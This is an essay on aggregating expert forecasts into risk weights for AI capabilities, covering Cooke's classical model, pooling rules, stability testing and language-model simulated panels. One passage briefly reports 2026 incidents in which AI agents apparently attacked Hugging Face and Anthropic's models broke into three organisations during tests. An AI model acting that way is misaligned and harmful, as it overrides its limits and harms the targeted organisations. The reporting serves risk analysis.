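The reason to extremise is that experts may hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each sees a separate clue that quadruples the odds. Both say 80%, so any average of their answers is 80%. Someone who had seen both clues would multiply the odds by 16 and say 94%, which is what extremising with $d = 2$ gives. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020) describes a more general result. If experts start from the same prior beliefs, an arithmetic mean that gives each of them some influence can't match how an ideal reasoner would learn from their answers, except in trivial cases.

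In a study of 69 geopolitical questions and 1,300 forecasters, Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that an extremised geometric mean of odds was the most accurate of the rules they compared. On the Metaculus questions, however, raising the odds to the power 2.5 worsened the score to 0.430. The best power depends on how underconfident a group is, which an analyst can estimate only from resolved questions.

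An AI risk panel should probably not use extremising. With rare events, it can push the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate of a disaster is 0.1%, and two experts each have separate evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would put the risk at about 9%. Extremising with $d = 2$ gives 0.01%, because it moves the forecast away from 50% instead of away from the base rate. Extremising also exaggerates differences between weights. In the five-expert example, it would cut B's weight from 0.25 to about 0.10. The members of a Delphi panel have usually read the same briefing pack and each other's reasons, so extremising has less separate evidence to recover.

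### Ranges, and agreement without a formula

When experts give ranges, whoever combines them must also choose what to average. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a risk lies between 1% and 3%, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 9% and 11%. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5% to 7%, a narrow range that both experts think is unlikely to contain the risk. Averaging the full probability distributions gives a distribution with peaks around 2% and 10%, and a 90% range from just over 1% to just under 11%.

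*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test of the first method on 33 expert studies. In 18 of them, the combined ranges missed the known answers often enough for a statistical test to reject them at the 5% level. Colson and Cooke add that "unwary practitioners" still use the method, which is easier to compute.

Instead of using a formula, a group can also agree on an answer through discussion, as SHELF requires. Members can then recognise that one of them has made a mistake, or that two of them are relying on the same report, which no averaging rule can do. But nobody outside the room can check how the group moved from individual answers to a shared one, and a confident speaker may have influenced the group more than the evidence did. If the pilot's five experts had agreed on 65%, a reader couldn't tell whether group B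 had been persuaded or had given in under pressure. The organisers can guard against this by comparing the agreed figure with the mean of the private answers and asking the group to explain any large difference in writing.

### How Cooke's method scores an expert

All of the averaging rules above give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In 1988, Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed an alternative, now known as the classical model, that weights each expert by their performance on seed questions. These expert weights determine how much each expert's answers count and are separate from the risk weights.

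For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, an equal chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time on average. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

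The analyst then compares the actual counts $o_k$ with the expected counts $e_k$:

$$T = 2\sum_k o_k \ln\frac{o_k}{e_k}, \qquad C = \Pr\left(\chi^2_3 \ge T\right)$$

$T$ is zero when the counts match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score $C$ is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

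Suppose an expert's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. The first bin contributes 2 ln 2, or 1.39, the second contributes 8 ln(8/9), or −0.94, and the other two contribute nothing. $T$ is twice the sum, or 0.89, and $C$ is about 0.83. An expert with 5 in every bin has a $T$ of 20.4 and a $C$ of about 0.0001, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

| Counts in the four bins | Answers outside the range | Calibration score |
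|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 9, 1 | 3 of 20 | 0.83 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0 of 20 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

The score falls very quickly. Going from 6 misses to 10 divides it by more than 700.

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also has an information score:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{ik}}$$

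$N$ is the number of seed questions, $p_k$ is the probability of bin $k$, and $r_{ik}$ is the share of question $i$'s full range that bin $k$ covers. The full range spans every expert's figures and the true answer, plus an extra 10% at each end. If the range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23 on that question, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, but is zero if $C$ is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 always gives the wide ranges and the one with 0.0001 always gives the narrow ones, the first still gets about 1,200 times as much weight, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

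### Whether performance weights do better

The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed took place between 2006 and March 2015 and had panels of 4 to 21 experts. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one study on the seed questions used to set the expert weights, but this proves little because the weights were fitted to those answers. Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

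Performance weighting had a much smaller advantage on these held-out questions. Its combined score, calibration times information, was 3.4 times as high as that of equal weighting on the questions used for fitting, but only 1.4 times as high on the others. On the held-out questions, it was twice as informative as equal weighting, but its calibration score was about 75% as high, so its ranges were narrower but less reliable. That is useful for someone who needs a precise estimate, but less obviously so for a panel on catastrophe, where overconfidence is the greater danger.

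Critics had already raised doubts about performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their answers to the rest, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the test to 40.

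Cooke replied that testing his method by removing one question at a time is biased against it. In his example, two experts forecast coin tosses, and one gives heads an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the pooled forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the pooled chance of tails drops to 32% for the removed toss, which was a tail. The objection is fair, but it supports using a better test rather than the method itself.

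*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes two criticisms of earlier comparisons by Cooke and Louis Goossens. Cooke and Goossens tested the method on the same questions that had set the expert weights, and they judged it by the same formula that it uses to choose experts. Setting the weights with some questions and testing the method on the others answers the first criticism but not the second. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues partly answered the second by finding that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies, so they are far weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

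Another advantage of equal weights is that they add no uncertainty of their own. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites this argument from Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, and notes that more seed questions allow better estimates of an expert's skill. With few questions, a single one can greatly affect the estimate. Colson and Cooke found that leaving out one question could change an expert's calibration score threefold or more.

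### Too few relevant seed questions

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% scored below 0.05. Half of those 45 studies had 10 or fewer seed questions.

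Some of the low scores may be undeserved. The formula assumes that seed questions are independent, but many of their outcomes have a common cause. If an unexpected wave of political violence affects eight regions at once, an expert who reasonably failed to foresee it will look wrong eight times. In Calleo's simulations, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on the usual measure, when only 5% should have.

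One of Calleo's case studies used 21 questions about terrorist attacks and conflicts in different regions and periods. Under his main assumptions, they provided about as much information as 11 independent questions. All 15 experts who had answered every question scored below 0.001, and the method gave one of them 98.2% of the total weight. Correcting for causes shared between questions raised the scores, but the panel still performed poorly.

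Seed questions about AI would probably have the same problem. Twenty questions about next year's test scores all depend on how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will miss many of them together. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones.

Questions on other subjects would be more independent but less relevant. A panel could ask about reported losses from cybercrime, the results of laboratory trials with novices, or the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. None of these questions would test whether an expert can judge how likely a capable group is to attempt mass murder. The XPT found almost no relation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk, so weighting experts by their answers to such questions could reward a skill that has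 little bearing on the answer.

Performance weighting also tends to give one or two people most of the influence. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight, the optimised cut-off left the equivalent of only 1.2 to 1.5 experts with any influence, and predictions of new answers were hardly better than with equal weights. Without the cut-off, the equivalent of three to five experts kept their influence, and the error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. Panels that want to use seed questions should leave out the cut-off. For catastrophic risks, it would be safer still to use the seed questions to find and retrain badly overconfident experts before the first round, and then weight everyone equally.

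### Pooling harms or pooling weights

Analysts have to combine the experts' answers and normalise them, which means dividing by a total so that the risk weights add up to 1. The order of these steps can change which capability gets the largest weight. Ana, Ben and Cleo, the invented experts from the discussion of disagreement, expected biological assistance to add 600, 60,000 and 100 deaths a year respectively, and cyber offence to add 400, 40,000 and 900. Normalising each expert's answers separately gives biological assistance weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1.

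If the analyst adds up the deaths first, biology has 60,700 out of 102,000 and gets a weight of 0.60. If the analyst calculates each expert's weights first and then averages them, biology gets 1.3/3, or 0.43, and cyber offence becomes the more heavily weighted capability. The other rules give different answers again:

| Rule | Weight of biology, pooling harms first | Weight of biology, normalising first |
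|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With medians, the order reverses the ranking in the opposite direction. With the geometric mean it makes no difference, because multiplying all of one expert's figures by 100 raises both capabilities by the same factor. (The geometric means of the experts' weights don't add up to 1, so the analyst has to normalise once more at the end. Here they are 0.33 for biology and 0.52 for cyber offence, and dividing 0.33 by their total gives 0.39. Medians may need the same step when there are more than two capabilities.)

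The difference between the two means has a simple explanation. If $\Delta_{ei}$ is the harm that expert $e$ attributes to capability $i$, $D_e$ is that expert's total and $w_{ei}$ is that expert's weight for the capability, then

$$\frac{\sum_e \Delta_{ei}}{\sum_e D_e} = \sum_e \left(\frac{D_e}{\sum_f D_f}\right) w_{ei}$$

Pooling the harms first is therefore the same as averaging the experts' weights, with each expert's influence proportional to the total harm they expect. Ben's estimates make up 98% of the pooled deaths, so he has 98% of the influence. In the earlier five-expert example, normalising first would give capability B a mean weight of 0.41 instead of 0.88.

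Pooling harms first is right when the score is meant to track expected harm and the experts' totals are serious estimates in the same unit. Ben may be wrong, but far more lives depend on the weights if he is right than if Ana or Cleo is right, so his view of how the harm divides should count for more.

Normalising first is right when the totals are missing or can't be trusted. Swing weighting with points gives only ratios, so there are no harm estimates to pool. Totals may also reflect the question's format more than people's beliefs, as they did in the public survey, where asking for odds instead of percentages changed the answers about a millionfold. If Ben's figures are a hundred times Ana's mainly because he is unused to small numbers, there is no reason to give him a hundred times her influence.

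A panel that asks for expected deaths should normally pool the harms first, because that matches the definition of a risk weight. If one expert then accounts for most of the total, as Ben does, the organisers should say so and also publish the other set of weights.

The order of averaging and multiplying also matters when experts estimate the steps of an attack separately. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 50% success rate, and another expects 10 attacks with a 10% success rate. They expect 50 successes and 1 success, an average of 25.5. Averaging the steps first gives 55 attacks at 30%, or 16.5 successes. If the two experts swapped success rates, they would expect 10 and 5 successes, but averaging the steps first would still give 16.5, more than either expects. Murray, Barrett and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by picking one expert at random for each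 run and using that expert's estimates for every step, which also gives each expert equal influence.

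## Testing whether the weights are stable

Weights that look exact can still depend heavily on who answered, how the organisers worded the question and when they asked it. Five tests measure this dependence. Each has been used before, but nobody seems to have run all five on weights for AI capabilities.

| What changes | Statistic | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The round | Share of its weight that each expert moves | A small malware pilot |
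| The panel | Gap between panels, compared with the gap that chance would produce | The same pilot, with two groups |
| The experts sampled | How often one item still outranks another | Published intervals from the MIT Delphi |
| The wording or scale | Gap between random halves given different versions | Surveys on automation and extinction |
| The date | Each expert's change on a repeated question | One LEAP question, about AI's impact |

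### Between rounds and between panels

If $w_{ei}$ is the weight that expert $e$ gives capability $i$ in one round and $w'_{ei}$ is the weight in the next, the share of weight she has moved is

$$m_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\,w'_{ei} - w_{ei}\,\right|$$

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in weight twice, once for the capability that loses weight and once for the one that gains it. An expert who changes their weights from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 has moved 0.2 of the total weight. If another expert moves the same amount in the opposite direction, the panel's average doesn't change, even though both experts have changed their minds. Organisers should therefore report the median of $m_e$ as well as the change in the panel's weights. They should calculate both using only experts who answered in both rounds, because otherwise a change in who took part can look like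 a change of opinion.

Saeri and colleagues considered stopping rules based on stability between rounds but rejected them because they thought readers would find them harder to interpret. Their paper gives no statistic for how far severity estimates moved between rounds. Such a statistic could overstate stability, because the later rounds of the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, and an expert who clicked through without reading would count as perfectly stable.

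Probabilities can also be more stable than the weights calculated from them. In the malware pilot, the five complete answers for the easiest puzzle averaged 28.5% before discussion and 27% after. But the chance of success without AI was 25%, so the uplift fell from 3.5 percentage points to 2, a drop of over 40%. For the hardest puzzle, the uplift rose from 32 points to 33.2. A capability that adds little harm will usually have the least stable weight in relative terms, so organisers should run the test on the differences used to calculate the weights.

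To test whether parallel panels differ by more than chance, the organisers divide the experts at random and keep the groups apart. They then compare the gap between the groups' weights with the gaps that appear when a computer reshuffles the same answers into groups of the same sizes. The pilot's two groups were too small for this test. Five people can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways, so even the division with the largest gap would come up by chance one time in ten.

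The MIT Delphi had a panel large enough to split but gave everyone the same feedback. For severity, the experts saw histograms, one another's comments and a summary labelled as AI-generated. The summary for misaligned AI began with the views of "concerned experts" and presented the sceptics' views near the end. That order may have had no effect, but a single panel can't show whether it did. The study could have tested this by splitting the panel in half and giving each half a separately written summary.

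Discussion also reduces the amount of independent information in the answers. If $n$ experts sit in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between members of the same group, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. Sixty people in four groups of 15, with a correlation of only 0.1, are worth 25. An analyst who treats them as 60 will publish intervals that are too narrow by a third.

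### Who happened to be sampled

An analyst can use the bootstrap to measure how much the weights depend on which experts answered. The analyst draws a new panel of the same size at random from the existing one, allowing repeats, recalculates everything, and does this several thousand times. Saeri and colleagues used this method to calculate the 95% intervals they published for the chance of catastrophe from each risk.

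Those intervals allow a rough test of the ranking. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. Dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% with an interval from 16.9% to 26.4%, therefore has a standard error of 2.4 points. Weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0% with an interval from 15.1% to 27.5%, has one of 3.2. If the two estimates are independent and roughly normal, the chance that the first truly outranks the second among experts of this kind is

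$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{21.5 - 21.0}{\sqrt{2.4^2 + 3.2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.13) \approx 0.55$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is hardly better than tossing a coin. The other comparisons are less close:

| Dangerous capabilities compared with | Gap in points | Chance that it truly ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | 55% |
| Power centralization | 3.5 | 81% |
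| Competitive dynamics | 4.9 | 92% |
| False information | 8.7 | over 99% |

On the same assumptions, dangerous capabilities has about a 47% chance of ranking first among these five risks, weapons and cyberattacks has a 40% chance, and the other three have a combined 13% chance. It is safe to describe the first two as near the top, but not to call either one first.

The estimates aren't independent, because many experts rated several risks and a worried person probably gives high answers to all of them. That makes the gaps more certain than the table suggests. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two averages, the 81% would rise to about 88%, but the 55% only to 57%, because that gap is so small. The study's data are public, so anyone can calculate these percentages properly by resampling experts and keeping each expert's answers together, instead of treating each risk separately.

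The uncertain order matters because the weights may not be nearly equal. If an analyst treated these two categories as capabilities and weighted them by their chances of catastrophe, dangerous capabilities would get a weight of 0.51, with a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.60. In the first example of two models and two capabilities, changing a weight from 0.55 to 0.60 was enough to reverse the result.

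Saeri and colleagues required at least ten ratings per risk before calling a result stable, and every risk met this requirement. Ten is a low minimum when answers vary this much. With the spread implied by the interval for weapons and cyberattacks, a panel of ten would have a 95% interval of about 18 points on either side of the average.

None of this measures whether the experts are right. If 100 experts all answered 20% because they had read the same mistaken article, every redrawn panel would also answer 20%, and the interval would have zero width. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such probabilities, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, are "not the result of a validated model or method". Its objection is to forecasts of existential risk rather than to quantified forecasts in general, but it applies to any weight that depends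 on the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and resampling can't resolve it.

A larger sample doesn't remove disagreement either. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. With ten times as many responses, the survey would have estimated the median of 10% more precisely, but those two groups would have been just as far apart.

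The ordinary bootstrap also ignores each expert's own uncertainty, which accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, according to Murphy and colleagues. An analyst who has ranges as well as best guesses can include this uncertainty by drawing an expert and then a value from that expert's range.

### Wording and scale

The clearest evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will be able to do all human work. It gave some of them a description in terms of tasks, with unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Others got a description in terms of occupations, with every occupation fully automatable. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

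| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was always at least 69 years later. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and judges, and of reasons other than skill for keeping a person in the job.

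The wording of a capability level could easily change a panel's risk weights. For example, the panel could describe the high level of AI research as "does every task in an AI laboratory" or "replaces every researcher in an AI laboratory", which sound alike. But if experts expect the second to happen a few decades later than the first, its harm may fall outside the study's time horizon, and AI research would lose most of its weight.

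The same surveys included differently worded questions about extinction. In 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the version where this happened because people couldn't control AI systems, the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the result suggests that people find a disaster more likely when the question includes a cause. If a panel read a vivid scenario for one capability and only a definition for an equally dangerous one, an effect of this size would change the two capabilities' weights from 0.5 each to 0.67 and 0.33.

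In the public survey that accompanied the XPT, asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. Such an effect needn't change the weights if it is the same for every capability, but it will if it differs between them. If the odds format divides estimates for cyber offence by 1,000 and those for biological assistance by 3,000, two equal weights become 0.75 and 0.25. Nobody seems to have tested how the format affects the relative weights of several capabilities. An organiser should at least use the same format for all of them.

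People who publish a survey result sometimes misread their own question. LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism, the institute changed the report to match the question. Anyone who had used the 23% as the probability of rapid progress in a formula for the risk from AI research would have been using an expected share of the panel instead. In a later wave, the institute avoided this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

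The best test is to give random halves of the panel different versions and compare their weights, but with a small panel this will miss many differences. If experts' weights for a capability have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each half has 20 people, the two averages can easily differ by 0.12 through chance. An organiser with fewer experts can ask the same people both versions a few weeks apart, or test the wording beforehand on a few hundred non-specialists. Saeri and colleagues tested their severity scale on six experts who thought aloud as they answered. They found the problem with the $10 billion threshold this way, but six interviews can't show how far the new threshold moved the estimates. They acknowledge that small changes to the scale could push individual risks above or below the 10% line used in their headline finding.

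### Change over time

In the first question LEAP repeated, panellists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average forecast rose slightly, but the Forecasting Research Institute also reports much larger individual changes. Of the panellists who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

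The gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster narrowed from 0.36 levels to 0.17 over the same nine months. If the weights were based on one group in 2025 and the other in 2026, the difference between the two years would reflect the change of panel as well as any change in opinion.

This question was about impact, which may be good or bad, and LEAP hasn't published a repeat of its risk questions. When it does, a change in the total will have two possible sources. Experts may have come to expect faster progress, or they may think a given amount of progress is more dangerous than they did before. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall forecast of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The corresponding figures were 0.08% and 1% with slow progress, and 1% and 5% with rapid progress. If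 slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the overall figures would imply a chance of rapid progress of

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.08}{1 - 0.08} \approx 0.24 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.25$$

Medians don't have to combine this way, and progress could also fall between the two scenarios, so the agreement may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a repeat survey could separate changes in how likely respondents think rapid progress is from changes in how dangerous they think it would be. If the implied chance of rapid progress rose to 0.5 and the other figures stayed the same, the forecast for 2030 would rise to 0.54% even though no one had changed their mind about the danger. This kind of change matters little for weights that assume stated levels of capability, but a change in the forecasts for each scenario would matter a great deal.

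The available risk figures also predate events that could have changed them. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The MIT Delphi had ended the previous November, and LEAP's risk survey closed on 10 June. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's next wave, which asked about benefits and closed on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

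No human panel appears to have answered the same risk questions since the incidents, and on 11 September the Forecasting Research Institute was still using the June figures to represent expert opinion. We therefore don't know how the incidents affected the weights. An expert might raise the weight of cyber offence because the agents broke into real systems, or might decide that the more serious lesson was about control, which a score for cyber skill doesn't measure. It would be particularly useful to ask the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration again, since real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking were among their cruxes.

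### When to ask again

A panel should set its triggers before it publishes. Otherwise, whoever dislikes the weights can always find a reason for another survey, and whoever likes them can always find a reason to wait. Four kinds of event seem sufficient:

- A system reaches the stated high level of any capability, since the range behind the weight then no longer covers the systems people want to compare.
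- A field trial or a real incident falls outside the range the panel gave for uplift or harm, or happens by a route the questions left out.
- Safeguards change substantially. Two days after LEAP's risk survey closed, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.
- A year passes without any of these. With AI changing at its present rate, even that is probably too long for cyber offence.

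The organisers don't need to survey every expert again each time. If the changes in experts' weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, asking 56 of them again measures the average change to within about 0.04. Asking once soon after an incident and again three months later would be sensible, because the first answers will partly reflect how much the incident was in the news.

Automated forecasts could help decide when to survey the panel again. The dashboard in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses language models to update forecasts of biological, cyber and other AI risks every week. A sudden jump in these forecasts would be a reason to consult the panel, but not to change the weights directly.

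### How often two models change places

People who use a combined score mostly want to know which of two systems is more dangerous, or whether a new system is more dangerous than the last. Even a small uncertainty in a weight can put that answer in doubt, though a large one doesn't always. The most useful test therefore checks whether the ranking changes when the weights vary across their plausible ranges.

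In this invented example, a panel estimates how many deaths a year three capabilities would add, and two models have taken the tests:

| | Expected deaths added | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological assistance | 50,000 | 0.5 | 70 | 45 |
| Cyber offence | 30,000 | 0.3 | 40 | 65 |
| Persuasion | 20,000 | 0.2 | 50 | 60 |
| Combined score | | | 57 | 54 |

Model A scores as more dangerous than model B by three points. To test whether this result holds, the analyst draws a new value for each of the three harms from its uncertainty distribution, divides each value by the new total to get weights, and recalculates both scores. The analyst repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. One draw might give 35,000, 45,000 and 20,000 deaths, so the weights would be 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Model B would then score as more dangerous, by 57 to 52.5.

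If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' scores and $\Delta_i$ is the harm that capability $i$ adds, the difference between the combined scores is

$$S_A - S_B = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i\,(a_i - b_i)}{\sum_i \Delta_i}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the order depends only on the top line. Here A leads whenever 25 times the biological harm exceeds 25 times the cyber harm plus 10 times the harm from persuasion. How often that fails depends on which uncertainty the analyst puts in:

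| Uncertainty in the three harms | Draws in which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Sampling only, with standard errors of 8,000, 5,000 and 4,000 deaths | 10% |
| A factor of 3 either way, half of it shared by all three harms | 35% |
| A factor of 3 either way, separate for each harm | 40% |
| A factor of 10 either way, separate for each harm | 50% |

"A factor of 3 either way" means a 90% range from a third of the central figure to three times it, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. "Half" means half of the variance on that scale.

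The top row shows the result of bootstrapping the panel's average, and A's lead there looks fairly secure. The other rows allow for error in the average itself. A factor of 3 is modest by the standards of the panels that have judged AI catastrophes, and it already brings the comparison close to even odds. With a factor of 10, the weights are no use for judging which of these two models is worse.

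Uncertainty shared by all the capabilities affects the ranking less because it cancels out when they are compared. The analyst should therefore keep each expert's answers together in every draw. Mixing one expert's biology answer with another's cyber answer would treat a disagreement about the overall danger as a disagreement about the weights.

The scores matter as much as the weights. If model A had scored 55 on cyber offence instead of 40, its lead would be 7.5 points, and separate errors of a factor of 3 would reverse the order in only about 16% of draws. So a user can trust some comparisons made with a set of weights but not others, and simply calling the weights "robust" would hide this.

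Publishing the break-even weight also helps. If cyber offence and persuasion keep their ratio of 3 to 2, A keeps its published lead as long as biological assistance has a weight above 0.43. Readers who are confident in their own weight for biological assistance can compare it with 0.43 to decide whether to accept the published order, without needing the simulation.

### What to publish with the weights

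The MIT Delphi discloses more than most studies. Saeri and colleagues published their data, named the bank that funded the work and reviewed its design, and reported that 163 of the 826 invitees they could track completed the survey. They also state that many of the paper's authors had served as panellists. But the main text defines consensus as more than 60% of answers falling on the median, while a supplement puts the figure at 50%. That rule didn't apply to the severity estimates, but a similar inconsistency in a rule for weights could change the result.

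A published set of weights should come with at least the following:

- The exact questions, including the low and high level of each capability, the levels of the others, the safeguards, the catastrophe threshold and the time horizon.
- How the organisers found the experts, how many they invited, how many finished each round, and who paid.
- Every expert's first and final answers, with ranges and without names, so that others can redraw the panel or pool the answers differently.
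- The feedback between rounds, who or what wrote the summaries, and whether the form showed people their earlier answers.
- The pooling rule, the weights under at least one other rule, and any answers the organisers discarded, with reasons.
- The results of the five tests, or a plain statement that nobody ran them.
- The dates of the survey and the events that will trigger a new one.
- For any two models that the score ranks, the break-even weight and the share of draws in which their order changes, with the kind of uncertainty that went into the draws.

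## Using language models as simulated panellists

Updating the weights after every major incident would require a panel that can answer again within days, which human panels can't do. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyber scenarios, far more than its human panel could supply. Both teams therefore tried simulated panels, in which instances of a language model take the roles of experts and answer the same questions.

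### How a simulated panel works

Scalable Delphi, which Lorenz and Fritz released in February 2026 and have since revised, uses language models as the panellists and the mediator. The organiser writes the question and the evidence pack. Five instances of one model each receive a persona, such as an intrusion-detection specialist, a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and give an estimate, a plausible range and their reasons without seeing the others' answers. Another instance acts as mediator and summarises the spread of the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower figures, without attributing them or recommending a value. The five then revise or confirm their estimates, and the organiser takes the mean, or the median if the answers are skewed. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes per model, and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's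 Claude Opus 4.1.

SaferAI's own simulated panel was simpler. Murray, Quarks and colleagues ran five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted each persona to break a benchmark task into steps, consider what a system able to solve it could do for an attacker, make a first estimate, and think through its range before giving a final one. They used a single round because further rounds hadn't improved the estimates, so the panel produced five separate estimates rather than a Delphi exercise.

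### Predicting test scores

Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on questions with known answers. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. BountyBench tests systems on real software flaws, Cybench uses security puzzles, and CyberGym asks for working demonstrations of known vulnerabilities. Errors are in percentage points:

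| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with published results | 10 | 20 | 23 |
| Average error, GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Average error, Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Average error from guessing the mean of the other systems | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimated and actual success rates ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Memorised results don't seem to explain this, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores without any other data. Two openly downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the most expensive ones.

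However, the BountyBench correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 overstate the panels' skill. The benchmark has three types of task, and the systems fixed far more flaws than they found, so knowing which types are hard is enough to get a high correlation. Guessing the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the test but withheld the names and descriptions of the systems and benchmarks. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative values are probably a by-product of the design. Hiding a strong system's score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average guesses lowest when the true score is highest. On BountyBench, the correlation within task types fell to 0.30.

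The panels regained most of their accuracy when they learned the systems' names, while a description of the benchmark alone hardly helped. They were mainly placing a known AI system between other known systems. That skill is useful, but it is quite different from judging how many people would attempt an attack, for which there is no list of 20 similar cases with known answers. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel was shown. A risk panel faces the same situation whenever it judges a system more capable than any before it.

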